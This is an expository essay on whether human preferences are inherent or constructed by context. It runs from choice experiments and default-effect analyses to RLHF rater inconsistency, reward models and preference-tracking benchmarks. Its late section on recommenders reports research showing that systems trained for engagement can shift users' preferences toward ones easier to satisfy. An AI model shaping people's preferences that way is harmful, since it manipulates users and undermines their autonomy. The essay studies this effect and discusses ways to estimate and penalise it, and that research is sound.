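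The students began with 20 practice trials in one of four groups. The first group only read descriptions of noises, and the second read the descriptions and heard the noises. The third made easy choices between two noises that were equally loud and long but earned different numbers of points. The fourth made hard choices, in which the noise that earned more points was usually also louder. Everyone then chose between the noises in 45 pairs drawn from a new set of ten, listened to each noise they chose, and rated all ten. Hoeffler and Ariely counted a violation whenever a student chose one noise over another but later rated it lower.

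Among students who had heard the noises in practice without choosing, violations fell from 35% in the first nine choices to 21% in the last nine. They also fell significantly in the other groups, except the one that had practised on hard choices. Hoeffler and Ariely take this exception to mean that hard choices had already made those students' preferences more stable. But the total number of violations did not differ significantly between the groups they had planned to compare, so the evidence that hard choices stabilise preferences most is weak.

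The students also judged the stability of their own preferences poorly. Those who had practised on easy choices were surer of their later preferences than those who had practised on hard ones. Hoeffler and Ariely suggest that the students mistook the ease of choosing for knowledge of what they wanted. If so, someone who feels that experience has shown her what she really likes may only have made easy choices so far.

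In another of their studies, 39 students made 12 choices, each from three microwave ovens, and then rated all the ovens they had seen. They failed to choose the oven they rated highest of the three 60% of the time in the first half and 49% in the second. Choosing at random would fail 67% of the time, so the students were still far from having settled preferences.

Another problem is that Hoeffler and Ariely measured violations by comparing each choice with ratings that the students gave at the end. If a student's preferences drifted aimlessly, her last choices would still match her final ratings better than her first choices did, because less time had passed. Violations would fall even if her preferences had not become more stable. Such drift cannot easily explain why the hard-choice group showed no such fall in the study of noises, but it could explain part of the fall in the others. The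 students choosing microwaves also became faster and more certain about how much weight to give to price, capacity and power, which is consistent with growing stability but also with practice at the task.

Hoeffler and Ariely also tested the effect of a single choice. They showed 182 students pairs of products such as bicycles and televisions. Half of the students chose from each pair, and the others only read about it. The students then said how important each attribute was and gave a range of acceptable values around that figure. Those who had chosen gave somewhat narrower ranges, but a difference at least this large would arise about 11% of the time if choosing had no effect. The researchers had also asked the students to answer for the average student, so any narrowing partly reflected opinions about other people's preferences.

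If experience did make these preferences more stable, it could have done so by helping the students discover how much they had always minded a loud noise, or by leading them to settle on an exchange rate between loudness and points and stick to it. Measuring consistency cannot separate these two explanations. Comparing the average exchange rates of students who had practised in different ways would be more useful. If practice had helped them discover existing preferences, the averages should be the same, because the students were assigned to their type of practice at random. Different averages would be evidence of shaping, as the different prices were in the lottery markets. Hoeffler and Ariely analysed how consistent and how sure the students were, but not whether the groups valued quiet differently.

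Hoeffler and Ariely distinguish consolidating a preference from acquiring a taste. A person who consolidates a preference becomes more precise about a trade-off, whereas acquiring a taste changes which trade-off she thinks is best. Many people find their first beer unpleasant, start with sweet, light ones, and later prefer heavier, more bitter ones. Hoeffler and Ariely doubt that these drinkers are merely finding out what they like, because the drinkers say they like the lighter beers at the start.

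Simonson could answer that these drinkers were always disposed to like bitter beer after enough practice. That may be true, and it may even be useful if some people never acquire the taste and a researcher can predict who they are. But the result of his test would then depend on how long the trial lasts. It would find a dormant liking for bitter beer in few people after one glass, and in many more after a year of drinking. If the year counts as part of the test, the dormant preference includes any taste that a year of drinking can produce.

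## How much can be recovered by varying the context on purpose?

People always taste, use or choose a thing in some context, so researchers cannot observe preferences without one. They can, however, vary the context deliberately and record how choices change. How much this reveals depends on what they assume about how context affects people.

### Choices under two defaults

A *default* is the option people get if they do nothing. Suppose a university tosses a coin to decide whether each new student's default is meal plan A or meal plan B, and lets students switch. Among students whose default is A, 70% end up with A, compared with 40% of those whose default is B.

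In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) work out what can be inferred from such figures when each person chooses only once. They assume that a default may attract people but never repels them. The 40% of students who take A when B is the default would therefore also take A when A is the default. Likewise, the 30% who take B when A is the default would take B in either case. The remaining 30% follow the default.

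Goldin and Reck also assume that people who would choose the same option either way prefer it, so 40 of the 70 consistent students, or 57%, prefer A. The choices don't show what the followers prefer. The share of all students who prefer A could therefore be anywhere from 40%, if every follower prefers B, to 70%, if every follower prefers A. A larger sample would not narrow this range. A constructionist might say that the followers have no preference between the plans, in which case there is nothing more to find out about them.

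Those who think the followers do have preferences need a further assumption to narrow the range. If following the default is unrelated to which plan a student prefers, the followers will resemble the other students, and 57% of all students prefer A. That might be true if followers are simply busy, but not if students who prefer A feel strongly about it and those who prefer B hardly care, because more of those who prefer B would then follow the default. Someone who is sure only that students who prefer B are more likely to follow the default can still say that between 40% and 57% of all students prefer A.

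The university could also collect more data by sending a reminder to a random half of the students. Suppose that among them, 65% choose A when A is the default and 55% choose A when B is. Then 55% always choose A, 35% always choose B and only 10% follow the default, so the range shrinks to between 55% and 65%. The reminder made another 20% of students consistent, and three quarters of those chose A. This works only if the reminder makes students pay attention without favouring either plan.

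The range can also be much wider, because some students may distrust whatever the university picks for them and take the other plan. If up to 30% of students do this, the share who always choose A could be as low as 10%, and the share who prefer A could be anything from 10% to 100%. Goldin and Reck point out that most people may then choose one option under both defaults even though most prefer the other.

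They applied their method to an American company that changed its pension plan in 1998. When new employees had to sign up, 49.1% joined, and when the company enrolled them automatically, 85.9% stayed in. If the default repelled nobody, 63.2% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of those preferred to join. The estimate for all employees depends on the assumptions:

| Assumption about the default and its followers | Employees who prefer to join |
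| --- | --- |
| The default may repel some people | 35.0% to 100% |
| The default repels nobody | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| It also holds that followers are no keener to join than consistent employees | 49.1% to 77.7% |
| Followers have the same preferences as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 75.0% |
| Within such groups, employees depart from the default only if enough is at stake for them | 69.2% |

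The last three rows all assume that nobody rejects an option because it is the default. Better-paid employees were more consistent and more inclined to join, which gives some support to the third row. We cannot tell from the choices alone whether 75.0% or 69.2% is closer to the truth.

Even a consistent choice reveals a preference only if no other influence pushes people the same way under both defaults. Young, low-paid employees often preferred not to join, and Goldin and Reck consider whether they valued money now too highly, which would have affected their choice under either default. They also offer a more sensible reason, which is that employees had to stay two years to keep the company's contributions. Groups whose members tended to leave earlier were less keen to join.

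Past context raises the same difficulty. Some of the students who would choose meal plan A under either default may have grown to like such meals by eating them throughout their school years. The method would correctly count these students as preferring A, but it would not show whether they would have preferred A after a different childhood, because the university varied only the default.

### Models that estimate both parts

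With choices from many different option sets, researchers can try to estimate the inherent and constructed parts of Tversky and Simonson's formula, but they must first specify how context affects choice. Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan did this for the compromise effect in 2004. In one of their models, a shopper has stable underlying values, but each further gain within the set on offer adds less to an option's appeal than the one before.

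A simplified version with the headphones shows how this favours the middle option. Suppose that saving $60 and getting 12 more hours of battery life are each worth one point to a shopper, and that she counts points on each attribute from the worst option on display. With only A and B on display, A has one point for price and B has one for battery life, so they tie. When C is added, A has two points for price, C has two for battery life, and B has one for each. The totals are still equal, but if appeal is the sum of the square roots of the points on each attribute, A and C score √2, or 1.41, and B scores 1 + 1 = 2. Under the logit rule, B then gets 47% of choices and the other two get 26% each.

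An analyst can estimate the value of the points and the amount of curvature by comparing choices across sets of options. The value of the points represents the inherent part of the preference, and the curvature represents the constructed part.

However, a shopper without such curvature in her tastes could make the same choices because she takes the middle of the shelf as a guide to what average buyers need. The model may fit her purchases perfectly and still be wrong about her tastes. The mistake would matter if she learned that the shop stocks only expensive headphones, because she would stop treating its middle option as average, but the model would still predict that she buys it.

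For preferences that change slowly, the model of unobserved preference states that Kivetz and colleagues recommend is called a *hidden Markov model*. Netzer, James Lattin and Srinivasan applied one to customer relationships in 2008. Suppose that customers in a loyal state choose brand A 90% of the time and those in a wavering state 30%. From her earlier purchases, the analyst gives one customer a 90% chance of being loyal, and then she buys B. Her chance of being loyal falls to

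(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.56

If B was on promotion that day, her buying it is weaker evidence that she is wavering. Suppose that during such promotions loyal customers choose A only 50% of the time and wavering ones 5%. The probability that she is loyal then falls only to 83%, because loyal customers also often buy B during a promotion.

This separates a lasting state from a passing influence only if the analyst recorded the influence. If the shop has kept A at eye level for a year and nobody wrote it down, customers who respond to shelf position will appear to be in a loyal state until the shop rearranges its shelves. The hidden states therefore include long-lasting contexts as well as dispositions, and the analyst could not tell them apart by how closely the model fits the purchases.

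### When the context carries information

Even when a change of context is well recorded, its effect is ambiguous if people learn something from the change. Kivetz and colleagues raised this possibility for the middle option in *Extending Compromise Effect Models*. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) argue in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* that it applies much more widely, including to defaults and wording.

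A 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate describe the same outcomes. But speakers tend to mention survival when it is higher than usual, so a patient who is told the survival rate can reasonably infer that the treatment compares well with others. This inference can change her judgement of the treatment without changing her wish to survive. When researchers blocked such inferences, wording had a weaker effect on people's judgements.

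Defaults can similarly work as advice. In one experiment, some participants read that policymakers had made everyone an organ donor unless they opted out, and others read that people had to opt in. The first group more often concluded that the policymakers thought donating was a good idea. When other participants set the policy themselves, those who favoured donation were much more likely to make it the default, so the inference was sensible.

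The meal-plan calculation assumes that students learn nothing relevant to their preferences from the default. A student who takes the default because she trusts the university's judgement is following advice, which would undermine the calculation. Goldin and Reck doubt that following advice explains much in their pension data. The company set the contribution of automatically enrolled employees at 3% of salary. Other employees might have moved towards that rate if they had taken it as a recommendation, but they did not.

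The set of options can also be informative. In an experiment by Sher and McKenzie, participants proposed salaries for programmers. Candidate A had a grade average of 3.8 and had written 10 programs in an invented language, while Candidate B had an average of 3.1 and had written 70. People who saw one candidate offered more to A, but people who saw both offered more to B. Nobody could know whether 10 programs in an invented language was a lot, and people who had seen different candidates gave very different estimates of what was normal. The apparent reversal of preference may therefore reflect what participants learned from the options.

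Sher and McKenzie then gave those estimates to new participants, who each saw only one candidate. The salaries they assigned showed the same reversal. Changing what people believed about how much experience is normal was therefore enough to produce the reversal, without changing how much they valued experience.

People can even choose in a circle for this reason. Johannes Müller-Trede, Sher and McKenzie described three sound systems by three invented attributes. A was better than B on two of them, B was better than C on two, and C was better than A on two. Someone who cares equally about all three attributes and doesn't know which differences are large will sensibly choose A over B, B over C and C over A. About a third of the participants reliably violated a standard test of consistent ranking.

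McKenzie and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask whether choices change by as much as people's beliefs would justify. Drazen Prelec and two colleagues did this in 1997 for the attraction and compromise effects. Participants said how their tastes compared with other consumers', then saw two or three products and estimated how good each was relative to everything on the market. From these answers, the researchers predicted how much a third product should change each person's choice. When the participants chose a week later, the effects were somewhat larger than predicted, but inference accounted for most of them.

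Only the part left over is clear evidence that people constructed a preference without learning anything, though it could also contain inferences that the questions missed. Invented languages and attributes give people an unusually strong reason to learn from the display, so inference may matter less when someone buys her usual coffee. Researchers can also reduce inference by telling people in advance the normal range of each attribute, or that a lottery decided what they would see.

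### Is there a context-free preference to recover?

All these methods treat some influence as a distortion and try to remove it. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden doubt that a settled preference always remains afterwards. They criticise economists who try to work out what people would choose if they made no mistakes. They argue that this approach assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each person, whose preferences are distorted before they show up in choices, and that its supporters have no psychological account of how such an agent would form preferences.

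In an experiment with coffee mugs, students who already owned a mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money typically valued it at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but the difference does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Another example is Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. Infante and colleagues imagine a version of him called SuperReasoner, who has unlimited knowledge, intelligence and self-control but the same feelings. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit would be, but he may still find no answer to which is better overall. If he then takes the more prominent one because he feels like it, he has made no error of reasoning. He could decide to prefer fruit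 everywhere for the sake of consistency, but he would be forming a new preference rather than discovering one Joe already had.

The argument is strong against anyone who assumes that removing mistakes must leave a complete ranking, but weaker against Simonson, who claimed only that people have some lasting dispositions. Joe may have lasting dispositions to like sweet food and to care about his health, yet have no settled way to trade one off against the other.

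Defenders of the approach can also point to cases in which a person's other aims show whether a choice was a mistake. If someone wants to pay as little as possible for electricity and picks the more expensive of two tariffs for an identical supply, it seems fair to call the choice a mistake, as Infante and colleagues accept. That judgement needs only the person's stated aim and some arithmetic, not an inner agent. Infante and colleagues had also criticised the work of the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who disputed their argument. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) they acknowledged that he did not fully endorse the approach they were attacking. But few choices are as clear as the one between tariffs, and Joe's is harder to judge because his two aims conflict.

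Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious method in 2009, which Infante and colleagues also discuss. It ranks one option above another only if the person's choices agree with that ranking in every context. A student might want at least $7 to sell a mug she owned but, if she did not own one, choose any amount above $3 over receiving it. In both situations she prefers the mug to $2 and $8 to the mug, so the method keeps those rankings. For amounts between $3 and $7, her choice depends on whether she owns the mug, so the method leaves the mug and the money unranked.

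This approach suits the question of inherent preferences quite well, because it keeps only the rankings that hold across contexts and leaves the rest open. But each new context can only remove rankings. If the student would pay no more than $1.50 of her own money for the mug, we can no longer say that she clearly prefers it to $2. A researcher who tests only two contexts may therefore report rankings that would fail in a third, while testing hundreds may leave very few rankings to report.

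To prevent this, Bernheim and Rangel suggest ignoring choices that people made when they could not pay attention, process the information or carry out their intentions. For example, if the student had not understood that she could sell the mug, her $7 would not count. The researcher needs evidence about her state of mind that does not come from the choice itself, because otherwise it would be easy to discard whichever answer was inconvenient.

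Economists and philosophers still disagree about whether this method escapes the criticism. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, argues that it does, once economists rethink why they measure welfare. Bernheim (2021), in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*, answers the objections himself and criticises Sugden's alternative, which judges policies by people's opportunities. Sugden has continued to defend both the criticism and the alternative. Much of the dispute is about how to judge whether people are better off. A researcher who wants only to predict choices in new settings doesn't need to settle that question to use rankings that hold across many contexts.

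### A combined experiment

A ranking that stays the same in every present context may still come from past contexts, so an experiment has to vary both. Suppose researchers recruit several thousand people who have never tried two herbal teas, A and B, which no shop sells. Each week for six months, participants choose a tea from an online menu. A random half see menus that give A the better display, and the other half see menus that favour B. The researchers then stop the deliveries for one week or six months, again at random.

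After the wait, half of each group choose from a menu that favours A and half from one that favours B. The results after the longer wait might be as follows:

| Share choosing A in the final test | Final menu favours A | Final menu favours B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier menus favoured A | 70% | 50% |
| Earlier menus favoured B | 60% | 40% |

The final menu changes the share by 20 percentage points regardless of which menus people saw earlier, and the earlier menus change it by 10 points regardless of the final menu. Because the menus were assigned at random, the 10 points cannot be explained by the artefact in Brehm's rating experiments, where people sort the items by choosing them.

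These figures also show that Goldin and Reck's method can miss the effect of earlier menus. If menus never repel anyone, 50% of the people with a history of A menus would choose A from either final menu, compared with 40% of those with a history of B menus. Researchers who varied only the final menu would class all of these people as consistently preferring A, even though the earlier menus must have made the difference for at least one person in ten.

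The final test should also hide people's earlier answers so that they cannot repeat them. The researchers can remove the order history and mix the two teas with others. A blind tasting is stricter, because even someone who remembers choosing A does not know which cup contains it. The researchers should also measure preferences in several ways, for example by choice, the price people will pay and the blind tasting. If the earlier menus affect choices and prices but not the tasting, people have probably become attached to a name rather than a flavour.

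In their pure forms, the three accounts of a steady choice make different predictions:

| Step | Fixed preference | Repeatedly constructed preference | Preference formed by past context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give random halves different menus for six months | Both groups choose A equally often | The groups differ from the first week, by a steady amount | The groups start alike and drift apart |
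| Wait, then show everyone the same menu | No difference between the groups | No difference between the groups | The groups still differ, perhaps less after a longer wait |
| Show random halves of each group opposite menus | The new menu has no effect | Choices follow the new menu and earlier menus have no effect | Earlier menus still matter and the new one has no immediate effect |
| Hide earlier answers | People still tend to choose as they did before | People choose as before only if the menu is the same | The difference between the groups remains |
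| Use choices, prices and a blind tasting | Each person tends to favour the same tea throughout | The favoured tea can change with the method | Earlier menus shift all three measures in the same direction |

In principle, the first and third rows each separate all three accounts. But if earlier menus formed a preference within a week or two, the first row would look much like that of a repeatedly constructed preference, so the later steps are still needed. Waiting and then showing everyone the same menu would reveal a preference formed by past context, but it can't distinguish a fixed preference from a repeatedly constructed one, whereas showing people opposite menus can. Real results would probably be a mixture, like the invented ones above.

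The experiment would have to be large. Detecting a difference between 55% and 45% with reasonable confidence takes about 390 people per group, by the usual formula for comparing two percentages. If the effect of the earlier menus shrank to a difference between 52% and 48%, detecting it would take about 2,400 per group. A small study that found no difference after a year could not rule out an effect of that size.

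The conclusions would also depend on similar people dropping out of both groups. If people who dislike A are more likely to quit when the menus keep promoting it, those who remain in that group will seem to have learned to like it. Participants must also not treat the menus as advice. The researchers can explain that a lottery arranged the menus, but some people may not believe it. The earlier menus could also have taught people facts about the teas, which would change their choices without changing their tastes.

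The wait must be long enough for temporary effects to fade. Someone like Lena, who keeps 99% of her disposition from one period to the next, would hardly change during the study. Six months of menus may also be too weak to form a preference that six years of them would. Choices, prices and tastings contain different amounts of noise, so their percentages could differ even if people did not construct a new preference for each.

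No menu is neutral, so the researchers still have to choose a reference context to say which part of the preference is inherent. They should test whether the answer changes when they choose a different one.

Finally, the researchers control only six months of each person's past. Two people who saw the same menus may have different preferences because one grew up drinking bitter tea and the other drank sweet squash. That difference would persist through every step of the experiment, so it would count as a fixed preference for the period of the study, even though an earlier context had produced it.

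## What follows for AI systems trained on human choices?

Developers of chatbots collect choices from many people, but they rarely vary the context on purpose as the tea experiment does. In their usual method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a rater reads a question and two answers written by a language model, then picks the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a *reward model*, a program that gives any answer a score. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

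The developers fit the scores using the same logit rule as in the shopper examples. The difference between two answers' scores determines how often raters pick each, and the developers adjust the scores to make the choices in their data as probable as possible. If raters pick A over B 73% of the time, the fitted scores are about 1 apart.

Raters normally work in the same interface, with the same instructions and two answers side by side, so the interface is a constant context. In Tversky and Simonson's formula, the difference of 1 is then the sum of an inherent and a constructed part, and hiring more raters would make the estimate of that sum more precise without separating the parts. Suppose that seeing two answers together draws attention to length, so raters pick the longer one even though they would have been just as happy with the shorter one if they had seen it alone. The reward model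 will then give longer answers higher scores, and the chatbot will write long answers for people who see only one answer at a time.

Developers can cancel some effects of how answers are displayed. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes an experiment in which people preferred the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Randomizing the order of the two answers in each comparison removes this kind of position bias on average, but it doesn't remove the effects of features that every comparison shares, such as the presence of a second answer.

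### Asking raters again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, had 10 raters repeat their comparisons after three days. The raters preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. When they had first called an answer only slightly better, they chose it again in 17 of 29 cases (59%), which is within sampling error of a coin toss. In the other 46 comparisons, they repeated their choice 74% of the time. The researchers therefore tested models only on pairs where the rater had called one answer much better.

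The 68% agreement is compatible with stable preferences. A rater who always leans toward the same answer in a pair, but picks it only 80% of the time, will match her earlier choice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. Even if agreement had been 95%, raters could still have been constructing their preferences anew each time.

Wu used the choice blindness method to mislead raters about what they had chosen. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of chatbot answers and explained each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant had picked an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

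Raters evidently cannot vouch for their choices afterwards. The result is weaker evidence about the choices themselves, because raters made them before the swap, with both answers in view. The second page showed only one answer, so some raters may have forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they picked.

Wu also reversed a random share of the choices in a public dataset and trained two reward models on the result. Reversing 16% of the choices halved the typical score difference in the smaller model, and reversing 33% halved it in the larger. The smaller model still ranked over 61% of pairs correctly when 30% of the choices were reversed. An example shows how this can happen. If raters pick A over B 88% of the time, the scores should differ by 2. With 30% of the labels reversed, A wins 0.7 × 88% + 0.3 × 12% = 65% of the time, and the difference falls to 0.63. The model still ranks A first,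 so the share of pairs ranked correctly barely changes.

Random reversals tend to cancel out, but a preference for longer answers created by the side-by-side display would push many choices in the same direction. If the test data came from the same interface, they would contain that preference too, and the reward model would do better on the test by learning it.

### Ratings with and without a preference behind them

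The conference paper *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should find out whether ratings express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. It distinguishes four kinds of response, with examples from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. Each example gives one person's scores for the same reply on different occasions.

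| Kind of response | What produces it | Example | Suggested treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but the task demands an answer | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater judges by whatever stands out at the time | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
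| Measurement artefact | The rater misreads the reply or the task | A reply that merely repeats the user's words: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, perhaps still unsettled | A reply agreeing with a user's political statement: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

The term "non-attitude" comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. He found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their earlier answers.

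Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in PRISM in which someone gave identical replies scores at least 15 points apart. They judged 57% to be non-attitudes, 32% constructed preferences and 9% artefacts, and found one unsettled genuine preference. They looked only at inconsistent scores, so these shares do not show how common each kind is among ratings in general. The classification also depended on what the researchers found plausible. For example, they called the scores for one greeting non-attitudes because they could not think of a preference that would explain them. But a rater could have a preference and still score that greeting lower when it appeared beside a livelier one.

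The evidence on wording comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. In three pairs of requests, both requests asked for much the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Wording clearly affected these ratings, but some raters may not have understood that the technical phrases were equivalent. Those raters could have had quite settled views of harm and lacked only a fact about reactors.

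Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the others. Leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. They take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results in one direction. But they measured inconsistency by the spread of a person's ratings across different requests on the same theme, adjusted for how that person used the scale. A rater who distinguishes carefully between mild and serious requests will also have a wide spread, so the filter may remove some of the more discerning raters. They acknowledge that it is still an open question whether filtering produces better reward models.

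Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks: repeating an item later, rewording it, reversing the order of the answers, and comparing ratings of different items that involve the same value. A rater who constructs the same preference each time in an unchanged interface will pass the first check, so rewording is more useful for finding constructed preferences. None of the four checks can show that one rater consistently takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. To find such differences, researchers have to study how people interpret the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that checking everything would be expensive and suggest repeating a small subset of items. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so developers could not use them to screen people in advance.

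They do not want developers to abandon RLHF. They say that many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer probably rest on stable preferences, and that even a constructed preference may be worth learning. They accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on it "can be defensible". But that 75% has to come from a range of contexts. If raters pick A 95% of the time in the only interface the developers use, the rate in other contexts could be 75% or 40%.

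### The same behaviour with opposite goals

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, varied the interface but kept the rewards fixed. Their raters compared short drives by a vehicle that lost a point for every move and gained one point for each coin and 50 for reaching a goal.

Suppose the goal is five moves away. One vehicle spends three moves driving away from it and collects two coins, for a total of −1. Another spends three moves driving straight towards it, for a total of −3. A rater who adds up the points so far will favour the first drive. But the first vehicle is now eight moves from the goal and can finish with 41 points, while the second is two moves away and can finish with 45, so a rater who cares about good decisions will favour the second drive. Both raters want points and disagree only about how to use them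 to choose between the two drives.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues brought raters' choices close to a given rule by showing them the relevant totals or training them in the rule. Changing only the question had a significant effect only for certain rules in certain settings. In a follow-up, people trained in one of the rules did not apply it to a new task, perhaps because the work was too tiring. These particular rules mostly lead to the same choice when raters compare single chatbot answers, so the size of the effects does not carry over to ordinary RLHF.

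The experiment illustrates what goes wrong when a program assumes the wrong rule. If raters pick the direct drive because it wastes no moves, a program that models them as adding up points could infer that they dislike coins.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed how general this problem is in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. They describe an agent by a reward, which says how good each outcome is for it, and a *planner*, which turns any reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour. Suppose a woman takes tea A from every menu. All of these descriptions fit:

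- Her reward R is higher for A, and her planner picks whatever has the highest reward.
- Her reward is −R, so it is higher for B, and her planner picks whatever has the lowest reward.
- Her reward is zero for everything, and her planner is the fixed rule "take A".

They predict the same choice from every possible menu, so an experimenter could never tell them apart by varying the context. With Tversky and Simonson's formula, an observer could move value between the inherent and constructed parts, but here even the direction of the preference is undetermined.

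Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest description, as scientists often do, does not help. Suppose the shortest computer program that reproduces everything the woman does is 1,000 bits long. The third description is that program plus a note that all rewards are zero, which might bring it to 1,010 bits. The first is about as short, because its reward can be "one point for doing what the program does", and the second adds little more than two minus signs. No description can be much shorter than 1,000 bits, because applying its planner to its reward is itself a program that reproduces her behaviour. All three are therefore close to the simplest descriptions possible.

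A realistic account would have to separate the choices that express her tastes from those that are slips or effects of the display. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this extra information probably makes the account longer, so a preference for simpler accounts would count against it.

Observers need an assumption that does not come from the behaviour, such as that people rarely aim for the opposite of what they want. Few would object to that one, and it rules out the second description. RLHF relies on the more specific assumption that raters choose by the logit rule, using scores that do not depend on the interface.

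### When the system supplies the context

A rating interface mainly measures people, but a recommender, the program that chooses which videos or songs an app shows, also supplies much of what they get used to. Lena's equation, with a weekly carry-over of 0.8, can describe a user who starts with no leaning between short clips and documentaries and whose app promotes clips with a push of 1. She chooses clips 50% of the time at first, 66% after five weeks and 73% after 20. An analyst whose data begin in week 20 will see a steady preference for clips, and an app that relies on that preference will predict her choices well. If the app had promoted documentaries equally hard, the data would have shown an equally steady preference for documentaries.

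In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and colleagues pointed out that a recommender trained to keep people engaged over a long period can score better by shifting their preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. Using simulated users, they showed how designers could estimate such shifts before releasing a system and penalise them in training.

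In 2024, Carroll and colleagues extended the analysis to AI systems in general by treating a person's preferences as something the system's actions can change. As Kanwal and Tran (2026) summarise in *Constructive Alignment*, different training methods can therefore favour the same person's preferences at different times. Imitating her behaviour favours her early preferences, while RLHF favours the ones she expresses after the interaction. A cautious designer might allow only actions that are at least as good as doing nothing by the standard of every preference she could come to have, but in practice this test might rule out almost everything except doing nothing.

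Kanwal and Tran conclude that designers cannot avoid influencing preferences and should set limits on how they do it. They propose five constraints:

- The system should not increase conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
- The person should endorse what happened when she looks back on it.
- The system should not shift her preferences too far or too fast.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
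- When her preferences are uncertain, it should keep her options open.

Kanwal and Tran express the limit on shifts as a distance between the preferences a person would be expected to have with the system and those she would have under some baseline. This distance depends heavily on the baseline. After five weeks with the clips app, the user's disposition is 0.67, which is a shift of 0.67 compared with a neutral app but zero compared with a rival that promotes clips equally hard. Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline open because it depends on culture and circumstances. For a tutoring program, for instance, they suggest a human tutor.

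The retrospective test also has a weakness, because it uses the preferences the person has at the end. Someone whom an app has taught to love clips may be grateful for them, and the limit on shifts would have to catch such cases. Kanwal and Tran present a framework without an experiment, so it is unclear how well anyone could measure the quantities it needs.

They do cite a randomised study of people who stopped using Facebook before the 2018 American election. These people consumed less news, became less polarised and reported greater well-being, so the platform had evidently been affecting them while they used it. To find out whether it had formed lasting dispositions, researchers would have to compare people with different histories on the platform after all of them had stopped using it.

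### Keeping up with a preference that changes

Even a system that doesn't try to change people's preferences has to notice when they change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do this, using 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations with an assistant. One user, a restaurant owner, at first finds stories comforting. After several events in her life, including a fire at the restaurant, she prefers step-by-step plans. On the eve of a radio debate, she asks for a boost of confidence, and the model must choose among five replies. One offers a plan, and another tells a story, which would have suited her months earlier.

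Li and colleagues simulated the users because real conversations do not show when or why a preference changed. They note that "the same history can be consistent with several sequences of user states", which is the identification problem again. They chose the preferences first and generated the conversations from them, so they know which preferences lie behind each conversation.

The most accurate of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. When the models were wrong, they picked the outdated preference 29.2% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. They were also 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. These differences are consistent but small, so most of the errors must have other causes.

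Li and colleagues got clearer evidence from a smaller test of two newer models, which received only the relevant conversations for 200 questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 27% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 58%. Adding one sentence that stated the new preference raised those scores by 22 and 11 points respectively, so the models had often failed to infer the change from the event.

To make the changes realistic, Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants named an experience they expected to have in the next two weeks and six preferences it might affect. After 17.5% of 470 of these events, two to five of the six preference ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of this movement may be ordinary inconsistency. The calculation leaves out cancelled or postponed events, which could have shown how often ratings move that far without the experience.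 The sample was also unusual, because 87% of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training.

In HorizonBench's simulation, life events change a user's preferences but the assistant's replies never do. It therefore tests whether a model can track preference changes it didn't cause. A model could do well on this test and still, in use, shape a user's taste and then track it accurately, as the clips app does.

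### Preferences that language models express

Researchers have asked whether language models have stable preferences. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) found that when models chose between pairs of outcomes, the choices of larger models fitted a single scale of value better. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that models' answers about cultural values varied with the format of the question. Both results can be true, just as the students' keyboard prices were coherent even though an arbitrary number had set their level.

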